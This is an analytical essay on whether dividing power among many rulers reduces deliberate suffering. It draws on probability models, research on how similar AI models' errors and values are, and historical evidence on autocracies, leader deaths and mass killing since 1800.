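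These benefits arise because one bodhisattva among 10,000 powerholders can achieve almost as much as one who rules alone. OscarD, a reader commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their work on moral trade, made the general point that concentrating power does not change the average share held by people with good values, but it does lower expected value if having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument they had meant to make. Moorhouse added that there might also be particular ways of producing a great deal of harm, so the expected amount of harm could grow with the number of actors much as the expected good does.

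Moorhouse's reply matters for the question of deliberate suffering because if a small share of power is enough to do most of the good that anyone wants done, it might also be enough to do most of the harm.

### If one actor could make the future worse than nothing

A destroyer in Forethought's model might set off a physical chain reaction that wipes out the universe, or start a race for space that wastes most of its resources. These would be terrible losses, but in the model the value of the future never falls below zero. An actor with the same power who wanted to torture people could make that value negative.

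To extend the model, suppose that one person in a million is a tormentor instead of a destroyer, while bodhisattvas and rivals each remain at one in 10,000. Suppose also that a single tormentor makes the future as bad as L perfect futures would be good. The expected value is then the value without tormentors multiplied by the chance of having none, minus L multiplied by the chance of having at least one.

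| Harm from one tormentor (L) | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Forethought's destroyer) | about 27,000 | 48% |
| 1 | about 21,000 | 46% |
| 10 | about 11,000 | 33% |
| 100 | one | about zero |

When L is 100, the first powerholder brings a one in 10,000 chance of gaining 1 and a one in a million chance of losing 100, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. Each additional powerholder lowers the expected value, because they are less likely to be the first bodhisattva but bring nearly the same risk of a tormentor. With 10,000 powerholders, the expected value would be about −57%.

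The right value of L depends partly on how much more suffering matters than happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives things like suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of things like happiness. L would then be between 4 and 10 if a tormentor could turn the whole universe to suffering as efficiently as a bodhisattva could turn it to flourishing. It would be higher if suffering took fewer resources to produce. If a given amount of resources could do a hundred times as much harm as good, spending 1% of the universe on the worst harms would outweigh perfect use of the other 99%.

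All the figures in the table are for worlds where one tormentor can harm everybody. If tormentors can harm only those within their own share, each of N powerholders has a one in a million chance of causing a loss of L/N. The expected loss is then L divided by a million, however many powerholders there are. Even with L at 100, changing only the harm function would give a world of 10,000 powerholders an expected value of about 43% instead of −57%.

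It seems more realistic to assume that a powerholder could torment only those within its own share. Destroying the universe might take a single act, but torturing everyone in it would mean conquering them and holding them captive. Forethought expects that other powerholders could probably prevent even unilateral destruction, for example by letting no one leave the solar system without a verifiable promise not to attempt it. They would have at least as much reason to prevent a conquest.

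Most of the benefit of adding powerholders in Forethought's models comes from creating good things, so its optimum is also not an answer to the narrower question of how to minimize deliberate suffering. Someone who cared only about suffering would want as few powerholders as possible if each tormentor could reach everybody, and would have no preference about the number if each could reach only a proportional share of people.

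On some moral theories, badness does not grow in proportion to suffering. *Better Futures* considers theories on which the total value of good things and the total disvalue of bad things each have a limit, and each approaches its limit once there is roughly a solar system's worth. On such a theory, a civilization covering 10²² stars would lose more than half its possible value if just one part in 10²² went badly. Because badness would grow far more slowly than suffering, dividing power would look disastrous even if suffering were exactly proportional to power. But MacAskill and Moorhouse find any meaningful limit on badness implausible. Once the world was close to the limit, such a theory could favor adding a vast amount of suffering in return for a small amount of good. It seems more sensible to say that twice as much suffering is about twice as bad, however much there is already.

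### Sadism, punishment and terror

How harm grows with power probably depends on the kind of cruelty. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, whether or not the sadist takes pleasure in it. This covers both people who want to watch others suffer and people who simply want more suffering to exist. Those who want to watch have limited time to do so, and might do as much harm with one city as with a continent. The others don't need to see the suffering, so they could use every additional galaxy to cause more of it.

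For the first kind of sadist, harm hardly grows with power once the appetite is satisfied, so a hundred rulers would cause about a hundred times as much expected harm as one. But the amounts may be small compared with what the second kind could do. Suppose that 99 of every 100 cruel rulers would stop after causing a millionth of the maximum possible harm, and the other would devote everything to cruelty. Dividing the world among a hundred rulers would then raise total expected harm by only about 1%, because the rare insatiable rulers account for almost all of it. If the 99 stopped at a thousandth of the maximum instead, division would raise the total about tenfold. Limited appetites therefore matter less the larger the world is relative to them. Buhler thinks it very unlikely that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism.

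Punishment depends on whom a ruler considers guilty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and do not want them to suffer extremely or permanently. If wrongdoers are spread evenly around the world, the harm from punishing them in this way would be roughly proportional to the number of people a ruler governs.

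Fanatics may think almost everyone deserves to suffer. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that their "wrongdoers" may include everyone who rejects their ideology, and so most of humanity. Many of those people will live under other governments. Suppose a fanatical state rules 10% of humanity, nine-tenths of its subjects are believers, and everyone elsewhere is an unbeliever. It can punish only the unbelievers it rules, who make up 1% of humanity. If it conquered the world, it could punish 91%. Its power would grow tenfold but the number of potential victims would grow 91-fold, so dividing power among states would help a great deal.

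A fanatical ruler is also unlikely to be satisfied early. The fanaticism essay argues that fanatics tend to have larger ambitions than others, citing Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" and the global caliphate sought by ISIS. A small fanatical state could still do harm out of proportion to its power through a purity spiral, or by creating new victims if it had the technology. The essay warns that fanatics with 1% of the universe could cause astronomical suffering, which holds even without these mechanisms because a hundredth of an astronomical amount is still astronomical.

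Political terror is a means to obedience, so a purely calculating ruler would stop once people obeyed. News of one arrest can frighten thousands, so larger states might need less terror per person. If a thousand public cases of torture could frighten a population of any size, a cruel ruler of the whole world would need only a thousand, while each cruel ruler in a divided world would need a thousand of their own. Expected harm would then rise in proportion to the number of rulers.

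Actual regimes have gone well beyond that minimum. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to invented treason. The fanaticism essay accepts that deterrence, information and social control were important purposes of the Nazi, Soviet, Maoist and Khmer Rouge camps, but says the suffering often seemed to exceed what those purposes required. Together with the case of North Korea, this makes it a reasonable first approximation that harm from political terror grows in proportion to power, at least while rulers can only victimize people they already govern. Rulers who could create their own victims would be limited by their resources and by how much suffering they wanted to cause, instead of by population.

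## Are the actors' values independent?

Dividing power evens out the results only if rulers differ from one another, regardless of how harm grows with power. A hundred governments that share an ideology might all turn cruel in the same decade, and the world would then fare much as it would under one of them. The calculations so far have mostly treated rulers' values as independent, but real rulers copy each other's successes, react to each other's threats and live through the same crises.

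### How correlation shrinks a crowd

The correlation between rulers, r, measures how well one ruler's cruelty predicts another's. It is 0 if knowing about one ruler reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if they are always alike. With n equally powerful, independent rulers, the variance is the single-ruler variance, σ², divided by n. If the rulers resemble each other, each pair also adds to the variance. There are n(n − 1) pairs, counting each in both orders, and each adds rσ²/n². The total is then:

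variance = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of actors is the number of fully independent rulers that would produce the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this measure for surveys, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to AI models. The table applies it to a hundred rulers who each have a 1% chance of being cruel.

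| Correlation | Effective number of rulers | Standard deviation of the cruel share (percentage points) | Most that adding rulers could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.26 | 5.5 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The last column is 1/r, the upper limit that the effective number approaches as the number of rulers grows. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 rulers to 200 raises the effective number only from 9.2 to 9.6.

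Banks made a similar mistake about mortgages before 2008. They pooled thousands of loans from different parts of the United States, expecting only a few borrowers to default at a time. When house prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at once, and many top-rated securities backed by the loans lost much of their value.

If harm rises with the square of power, correlation between the rulers' values also raises expected harm. With a hundred rulers, expected harm is 0.02% of the maximum if their values are uncorrelated, 0.12% if the correlation is 0.1, and 0.31% if it is 0.3. With a single ruler, it is 1%.

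Adding a different kind of ruler therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. Suppose fifty people seize power together, and the correlation between any two people's values is 0.5. They count as about two independent rulers, and so would a hundred such people. If the fifty shared power equally with fifty others whose values were just as correlated with each other but uncorrelated with the first group's, the number would rise to about four. Forethought expects extra powerholders to improve moral reflection, and that improvement could come from adding an ideologically distinct group, for example if a coup involved both an AI company and a government instead of only one.

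The effective number describes the spread of outcomes but is a poor guide to the chance of the very worst one. Suppose a hundred rulers form ten independent blocs of ten, and everyone in a bloc has the same values. The effective number is ten, and the chance that all hundred rulers are cruel is 1 in 10²⁰. Now suppose there are no blocs, but there is a 1 in 11 chance that a single worldwide movement gives every ruler the same values. The effective number is still ten, but the chance that all hundred are cruel is about 1 in 1,100. A worldwide movement is therefore far more dangerous than regional ones, even when the average correlation is the same.

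### Ideologies that cross borders

The period between the world wars probably came closest to such a sweep. Benito Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922, and Hitler tried to follow his example a year later with a failed coup in Munich. Communist parties formed around the world after the Russian Revolution of 1917, many under Moscow's direction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how, by the early 1940s, Nazi Germany controlled most of Europe, Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, Japan was fighting a brutal war of conquest, and Mao's communists were gaining strength in China. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded.

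Conquest explains part of this. Germany invaded most of the countries it controlled, and the Red Army later brought communist governments to much of eastern Europe. Conquest reduces the number of independent rulers, whereas contagion makes the same number of rulers more alike. China is a better example of contagion, because Mao's party won power in a civil war. The Great Depression also ruined many economies at once, and would have helped extreme parties even if none of them had imitated another. The formula treats imitation and a shared crisis the same way.

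Leaders who share an ideology can differ in cruelty, as Stalin and Khrushchev did. Humane ideas also spread. Over about 250 years, classical liberalism went from being the view of a few philosophers to an ideal that most governments at least claim to hold. The cases are too few and too entangled to estimate r, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Even a modest correlation between countries weakens MacAskill's argument that a whole coalition of democracies is unlikely to turn authoritarian. If each of ten democracies has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten will is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is also a 10% chance that a common movement determines the outcome for all ten, and that movement has a 10% chance of making them authoritarian, the chance rises to about 1%. Democracy scores have fallen in many countries since about 2004, which suggests a common influence.

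### Enemies who radicalize each other

Rulers can become more alike in cruelty even as their beliefs move further apart. The fanaticism essay describes "mutual radicalization", in which two extreme movements each use the other's violence to justify their own. In Spain in the 1930s, anarchists and fascists escalated toward civil war. In Weimar Germany, Nazis and Communists fought in the streets, and their combined share of the vote rose from 13% in 1928 to 56% in 1933.

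The official results match those totals, but they also show that the two parties did not grow equally.

| | May 1928 | November 1932 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazis | 2.6% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| Communists | 10.6% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Together | 13.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |

Most of the increase went to the Nazis. The March 1933 election was also not free, because Hitler had become chancellor five weeks earlier and his government was arresting Communists. November 1932 is a fairer end point, but by then mass unemployment had given voters another reason to abandon moderate parties. The results are consistent with mutual radicalization, but they cannot show how much of the increase it caused.

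If the same thing happens between states, a world of opposed ideologies is less diverse than it looks. Two hostile camps may disagree about most things and still treat prisoners the same way. A war or an arms race could then make both camps crueller at once, and having two camps would do little to moderate the total suffering.

Atrocities can also have the opposite effect by turning other people against the ideology behind them. Explicit support for Nazism has greatly diminished since its defeat, and membership of the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group, has fallen from between 3 and 5 million in the 1920s to a few thousand. When people react this way, cruelty in one place makes cruelty elsewhere less likely, so total suffering varies less than it would if rulers' values were independent.

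### Does competition reward cruelty?

Rivalry could make rulers alike even if nobody imitated or hated anybody else. If a trait helps to win wars or markets, powers without it will tend to adopt it or shrink. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that extreme competition would eliminate everything that does not add to power, including leisure, pleasure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering.

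An optimistic reply is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption". It assumes that a humane power can fight, trade and expand exactly as a cruel one does, and behave differently only when it uses what it has gained. Competition would then favour neither. Carlsmith thinks this may well be false, and gives the example of "locusts", beings that only want to consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted the galaxy for anything else would do that, so the locusts would get ahead.

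But a sadist would fall behind the locusts too, because torture also uses resources. Suppose one power reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while another spends a tenth of its investment on cruelty and grows by 2.7%. If they start out equal, the first will be about 18 times as large after a thousand years. The result is the same if the second power spends that tenth on helping people. Answering a question after the talk, Carlsmith said that sadists are "not necessarily competitive".

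Competition therefore seems more likely to push rulers toward indifference than toward cruelty for its own sake. Indifferent rulers could still cause enormous incidental suffering, much as factory farming does, but they would have no reason to torture anyone unless doing so gave them an advantage. In this case, the rulers' values could be highly correlated while the average level of deliberate suffering remained low.

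Terror sometimes benefits the power that uses it. Forced labour can be profitable, and a frightened population may be cheaper to govern than a contented one. Carlsmith warns that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and that the recent success of liberal societies spans only about a century. If so, competition would make every surviving power use terror, including those whose leaders disliked it.

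Historical evidence that cruelty brings an advantage is weak. The fanaticism essay notes that lethal experiments on prisoners, such as those by Nazi Germany and Japan's Unit 731, did not give either country a large advantage. Nazi persecution also drove away Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped Germany's enemies. On the other hand, the Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades, and full democracies on average spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian states.

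There may also be no single winning strategy for everyone to adopt. As Carlsmith puts it, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. If the best strategy depends on the surroundings and the opponent, competition could preserve a variety of values. Competition would also have little influence on powers too distant or well defended to threaten one another.

### How alike are AI models?

If AI systems hold power, or advise everyone who does, the similarity between their values will matter too. Copies of one model would have a correlation close to 1, so a million of them would count as about one independent actor. Models from different companies could be more independent, and researchers have compared their answers, mistakes and preferences.

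In the best-known study of answers, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models (AI systems that produce text) 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to the same request from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 10% and 20%. The causes are unclear, but could include shared training data and training on text that other models wrote.

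That comparison overstates the similarity, because any two answers to the same request share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that even answers expressing different ideas are more than 80% similar in 20% to 32% of cases. The original study's answers were that similar two to three times as often, so shared topics don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers involved a river. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so they cannot show whether people would have been more original.

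Mistakes provide a better test, because two good models will agree on correct answers anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

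Kohli had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors on the main test was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. Across three tests, the models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. Two models from the same company were only slightly more alike than two from different companies.

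The correlation was even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By Kish's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

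Stated preferences also seem to converge. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models had more similar preferences, perhaps because they learned from overlapping text. Larger models also tended to object more strongly to gaining power through physical force, though some capable models were exceptions.

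Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each possible choice represented a different value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The correlation between any two models' overall priorities was at least 0.99, while between pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this contrast may be noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions and most of the models answered tens of thousands. But all the people lived in the United States, so a worldwide sample might have varied even more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with people in five countries and found that people varied widely within each country, while the models mostly favoured secular values and self-expression. The main exception was that some models gave more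 traditional answers in Hindi.

Models differ when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of them, and disagreement was widespread on more than 70,000. Claude models prioritized ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to expose disagreement, so these numbers do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found a similar pattern on 100 moral scenarios. Five models' verdicts agreed closely on average (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement differed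 sharply between easy and hard cases.

### What similar answers show about values

None of these figures can be used as r in the formula for cruel rulers. A correlation of 0.99 between two models' priorities means that they rank values in nearly the same order. It does not measure how likely one would be to become cruel if the other did. Two models would have nearly identical priorities whether both were reliably humane or both had the same hidden flaw.

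Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave seven models and a group of people 500 moral questions. The three leading models matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of them. But when people and models explained which moral principles made an action wrong, their choices overlapped by only 35%, compared with 42% between people and 69% between the leading models. Two agents who condemn the same act for different reasons may disagree about a new case. A model's written explanation also may not reflect what caused its verdict.

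A model's statements about its values are also a poor guide to its choices. In the study by Huang and colleagues, models' answers to a questionnaire about their values correlated at only about 0.3 with their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at about 0.4. Giving advice about a dilemma is also very different from governing a country.

The studies make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies are independent. The models learn from similar text, go through similar training and make many of the same mistakes, so an unusual situation that led one to behave badly could affect others too. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, but if models' mistakes keep getting more alike as the models become more capable, newer ones will not be more independent.

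Similarity between models would matter less if they obeyed their owners. A hundred obedient copies of one AI, each serving a different ruler, would be about as diverse as the rulers. If the copies all refused to help with torture, their similarity would protect people.

### A shared norm against cruelty

A norm against cruelty that most rulers accept makes their behaviour more alike. It also lowers the average amount of deliberate suffering, which correlation alone does not do. However, the norm could fail everywhere at once.

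Suppose a hundred rulers share a norm against cruelty that has a 90% chance of holding. If it holds, each ruler has a 0.1% chance of being cruel, but if it collapses, each has a 5% chance. In the alternative world, the rulers share no norm, and each has an independent 1% chance of being cruel.

| | No common norm | Common norm that may collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of power in cruel hands | 1% | 0.6% |
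| Chance that nobody in power is cruel | 37% | 81% |
| Chance that over a tenth of power is cruel | about 6 in a billion | about 1 in 900 |

The norm lowers the average by about two-fifths and makes a world without any cruel rulers more than twice as likely. It also makes a large outbreak of cruelty far more likely than it is among independent rulers, though still rare. The norm reduces expected suffering if harm is proportional to power, but someone who cared mainly about avoiding extremes might still not prefer it. A norm with several independent supports, such as courts, religious traditions and treaties, would be less likely to collapse everywhere at once.

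## Do centralized states really go to extremes?

If concentrating power makes extremes more likely, we should see this in existing states. A dictatorship concentrates authority within its borders, while a democracy divides it among voters, parties, courts and legislators. Economists have mostly compared the two by economic growth, because nearly every country publishes growth figures. Mass killing is much closer to deliberate suffering, but it is harder to count and follows a different pattern than growth does.

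### Growth under dictators and democrats

Almeida and Ferreira tested Sah's conjecture that centralized societies perform more erratically. They found that growth rates differed more among autocracies than among democracies, and also fluctuated more over time within autocracies. Autocracies also varied more on some measures of policy, which suggests that government decisions cause part of the extra variation in growth.

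In a 2009 post, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, Caplan cites this study as finding that the variance of growth is 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies. The standard deviation is therefore about 2.1 times as large. Suppose growth averages 2% a year under both systems and follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points among democracies and 3.2 among autocracies. About 9% of democracies and 27% of autocracies would then have shrinking economies, while 2% of democracies and 17% of autocracies would grow by more than 5% a year.

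If there were as many autocracies as democracies, autocracies would make up almost nine in ten of the fastest-growing economies and three-quarters of the shrinking ones. NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* warns that people who look only at the successes will wrongly conclude that autocracy is good for growth.

Caplan also teaches that the two systems have the same average growth, as Sah's model assumes. He suspects that the figures for the communist bloc were far too favourable, and thinks that correcting them would strengthen the finding about variance. A commenter on the Econlib post (2009) asked whether the same correction would undermine the claim of equal averages, and it probably would. According to The Loop's *Playing the long game*, autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth, and democracy more likely than not improves growth on average. Concentrated power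 therefore seems to lower average growth as well as increase its variance.

The wider spread could have causes other than the rulers' characters. Cuberes and Jerzmanowski (2008), in *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals*, found that growth reverses more sharply and more often in non-democracies. In their model, undemocratic countries make it hard to start new firms, so the economy depends on a few industries and rises and falls with them. Replacing a foolish dictator with a wise one would then change little unless the new ruler also let new firms in, whereas it should change a great deal if Sah is right.

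### What happens when a ruler dies

One way to separate these explanations is to find cases where the ruler changes and little else does. Most changes of leader are unsuitable because the economy helps to cause them. A recession can lead voters to remove a president, and slow growth makes coups more likely. But leaders' deaths from heart attacks and plane crashes happen at more or less random times.

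Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used such deaths to isolate the effect of one person. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded assassinations, which might reflect changes in the country, and cases with too little data. That left 57 deaths from illness or accident. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after.

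The average change in growth was almost zero, because improvements after some deaths offset declines after others. But the changes were unusually large in both directions. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Ordinary fluctuations alone would give the difference between two five-year averages a variance of 2 × 6²/5 = 14.4. The variance around the deaths was 31% higher, an increase of about 4.5.

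If successive leaders are independent, this increase is twice the variance of a single leader's effect on growth. The variance for one leader is therefore about 2.25, and the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, a leader one standard deviation better than average would make the country about 16% richer than an average leader would. The true effect is larger if leaders tend to resemble their predecessors, because the comparison detects only differences between them.

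Autocrats accounted for the result. The standard deviation for autocrats was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in countries without political parties, and much stronger without a legislature than with one. These subgroups are small, but the results fit the idea that institutions inside a state can moderate its ruler. As a check, Jones and Olken reran the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

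China and Mozambique show how large the changes could be. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who established a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death in a plane crash. But both countries also changed in other ways, so neither case proves much on its own.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. This is compatible with the earlier result, because leaders can matter a great deal as a group even when we can rarely tell from growth data which ones were good. If growth fluctuates by 6 points from year to year, a ten-year average is uncertain by about 1.9 points (6/√10), which is more than the typical effect of a leader. If people struggle to identify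 good rulers after decades in office, they are unlikely to do much better in advance.

Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in civil or foreign wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are so rare that their sample could easily have missed an effect. Their evidence that individual autocrats matter is strong for growth but inconclusive for war, and they did not study how rulers treated prisoners or minorities.

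### Do some autocracies treat people unusually well?

Rapid growth is weak evidence that a ruler is kind, because selfish rulers may also want growth to win support and stay in power. If autocrats ranged from the cruel to the exceptionally benevolent, the difference should also appear in outcomes that matter more to ordinary people than to the regime.

Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, tested this with data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. They combined several indicators, including the priority each government gave to health, education and other public goods, into a score for "long-term benevolence". They agree that growth varies more among autocracies, and call this one of the most firmly established facts in the field. But they did not find that benevolence also varies more among autocracies.

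For any given score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. This pattern, called first-order stochastic dominance, means that democracies had the advantage at the top of the range as well as at the bottom. After adjustment for other differences between countries, democracies scored on average more than 0.85 of a standard deviation higher in every decade. There can still be individual exceptions, such as Singapore, which scored well.

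The score is an estimate of what governments care about, based on what happens in their countries, so poverty or war could make a well-meaning government look indifferent. It was also not designed to measure torture or persecution. It is still a better guide than growth to how much governments value their citizens' welfare. The result suggests that autocracies' high growth rates do not come from unusual benevolence.

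### Unified China and divided Europe

China and western Europe, which are roughly equal in area, can be compared over a much longer period. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe stayed divided after the fall of Rome, with 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) explains the consequences with a model that represents each region as a line, with people spread evenly along it. Invaders can attack from one end or both, and they do less damage the further they advance. An army also becomes weaker the further it is from its capital. Every ruler wants as much revenue as possible but must protect enough of the population to prevent a revolution.

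An emperor with no rivals inside the region spends only enough on defence to prevent revolt, and may also cut taxes to keep people content. Two competing states build larger armies to hold territory against each other, and those armies also protect more of the population from outside invaders. The empire is therefore more prosperous in peacetime, but a severe invasion does more damage there.

Suppose the empire's population grows by 0.3% a year but loses a third of its people once every two centuries, while the divided region grows by a steady 0.1%. After 200 years, both populations are a little over a fifth larger than at the start, even though only the empire has gone through a catastrophe.

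The historical evidence broadly matches the model. In 1750, taxes averaged the equivalent of about 12 grams of silver per person in China and 58 in Europe. Settled states fought each other more often in Europe, but the deadliest wars took place in China. Before 1750, China had five wars that killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. China's population fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million, during the Mongol invasions. It may have fallen by another quarter when the Mongols' Yuan dynasty collapsed in the next century.

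Population was about equally variable in China and Europe before the year 400, when empires ruled both, and between 400 and 600, when both were divided. A difference appeared only after China became more unified and Europe did not.

All these numbers are uncertain, and population losses can look larger than they were when an empire collapses. Official records show China's population dropping from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty fell in the third century. A modern estimate puts the later figure at 23 million, since much of the apparent loss was probably people the weakened state had stopped counting. Political division also did not protect Europe from the Black Death, its one continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome, because the plague crossed borders.

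The larger difficulty is that China faced a more dangerous enemy. Steppe nomads attacked it about 2.5 times per decade on average, and Ko and colleagues argue that this threat encouraged China to unify. They estimate that each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point increase in the long-run probability of unification. The nomads may therefore explain both China's unity and many of its disasters.

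A world government would have no such external enemy. In the model, an empire that faces no external threat spends nothing on its army, and the source of its extra volatility disappears. A world government could still suffer a rebellion or an internal collapse, which the main model leaves out. The model also assumes that all rulers have the same motives, so its results do not depend on whether a ruler is kind or cruel. Most of the deaths in these wars came from disease and hunger, and much of that may have been unintended. The comparison supports the idea that a single power is more fragile, but it provides little evidence that it is more likely to be cruel.

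### Mass killing since 1800

The most direct evidence about cruelty comes from the dataset in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which covers 116 episodes that killed 266 million people. The essay also divides deaths by type of regime, but only for episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the total.

| Responsible party | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
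| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |
| Groups other than governments | the remainder | roughly 7% |

These figures depend on what counts as intentional killing. The essay includes the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because of evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out the Great Leap Forward famine, which killed 30 million people, and famines in British India, which killed 25–30 million, because it treats both as unintended results of bad policies. For three nineteenth-century episodes, including China's Taiping Rebellion, the essay counts all deaths together because poor records made it hard to separate violence from disease and starvation.

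Adding the excluded famines would leave the totalitarian share at about 59%. The democratic share could rise to around 11% if Britain counted as a democracy, even though Indians had no say in its elections. The essay also leaves out most deaths in the Atlantic and Arab slave trades because they happened before 1800. Each trade killed more than 15 million people.

Democracies account for a small share of the killing partly because few people lived in them for much of the period. But if they governed a fifth of all the years of human life since 1800, their rate of killing would still be at most about an eighth of the rate in the rest of the world. If totalitarian regimes governed a tenth of those years, their rate would be about 13 times the rate everywhere else. These population shares are illustrative, but they would have to be badly wrong to remove the difference.

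Other counts support the same conclusion. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, who studied murder by governments ("democide"), argued that the more power a regime has, the more likely it is to kill people. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Data on Mass Murder by Government in the 20th Century* (2022), governments murdered more than 200 million people in that century, with communist regimes killing the most, followed by fascist regimes. That total excludes battle deaths, so it is more relevant to persecution than a count that includes the First World War.

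Estimates for individual regimes vary widely. Rummel attributed nearly 43 million deaths to Stalin's regime, about twice the 20 million that newspapers often quote. But the ranking of regime types by deaths would hold even if the estimates were far off. If the fanaticism essay's figure for totalitarian regimes were twice the true number, those regimes would still have killed about as many people as authoritarian regimes, and democracies would account for less than 5% of the total.

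It is harder to tell whether concentrated power caused the killing. A few regimes, above all Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, account for most of the deaths under totalitarianism, so the large death toll comes from few independent cases. Most of these regimes also had fanatical leaders. The essay attributes 174 million deaths to fanatics of all kinds, 138 million of them under totalitarian regimes. It argues that fanatics usually create totalitarian states to carry out their plans, so fanaticism may be the deeper cause. But fanatics without control of a powerful state would probably have killed far fewer people. The evidence fits a combination of fanaticism and concentrated power better than either one alone.

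### A bad extreme without a matching good one

Mass killing differs from economic growth because no government can kill fewer than zero people. An outstanding ruler can make an economy grow much faster than average, but a ruler who kills no one does not offset a massacre in another country.

Suppose democracies kill 1 person per 100,000 each year. Autocracies usually kill nobody, but each year an autocracy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5% of its population. Autocracies then average 5 deaths per 100,000 a year (0.1% of 5,000), even though they kill fewer people than democracies in 999 years out of 1,000. Variance and expected harm rise together in this example, whereas in Sah's model only variance rises.

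One objection is that atrocity datasets miss the good extreme because they don't record violence that was prevented. A strong ruler might prevent a civil war or stop one group from massacring another, so some autocrats could look less useful in the data than they were. But democracies prevent violence too, and the comparison of benevolence scores showed no sign of a group of exceptionally good autocracies.

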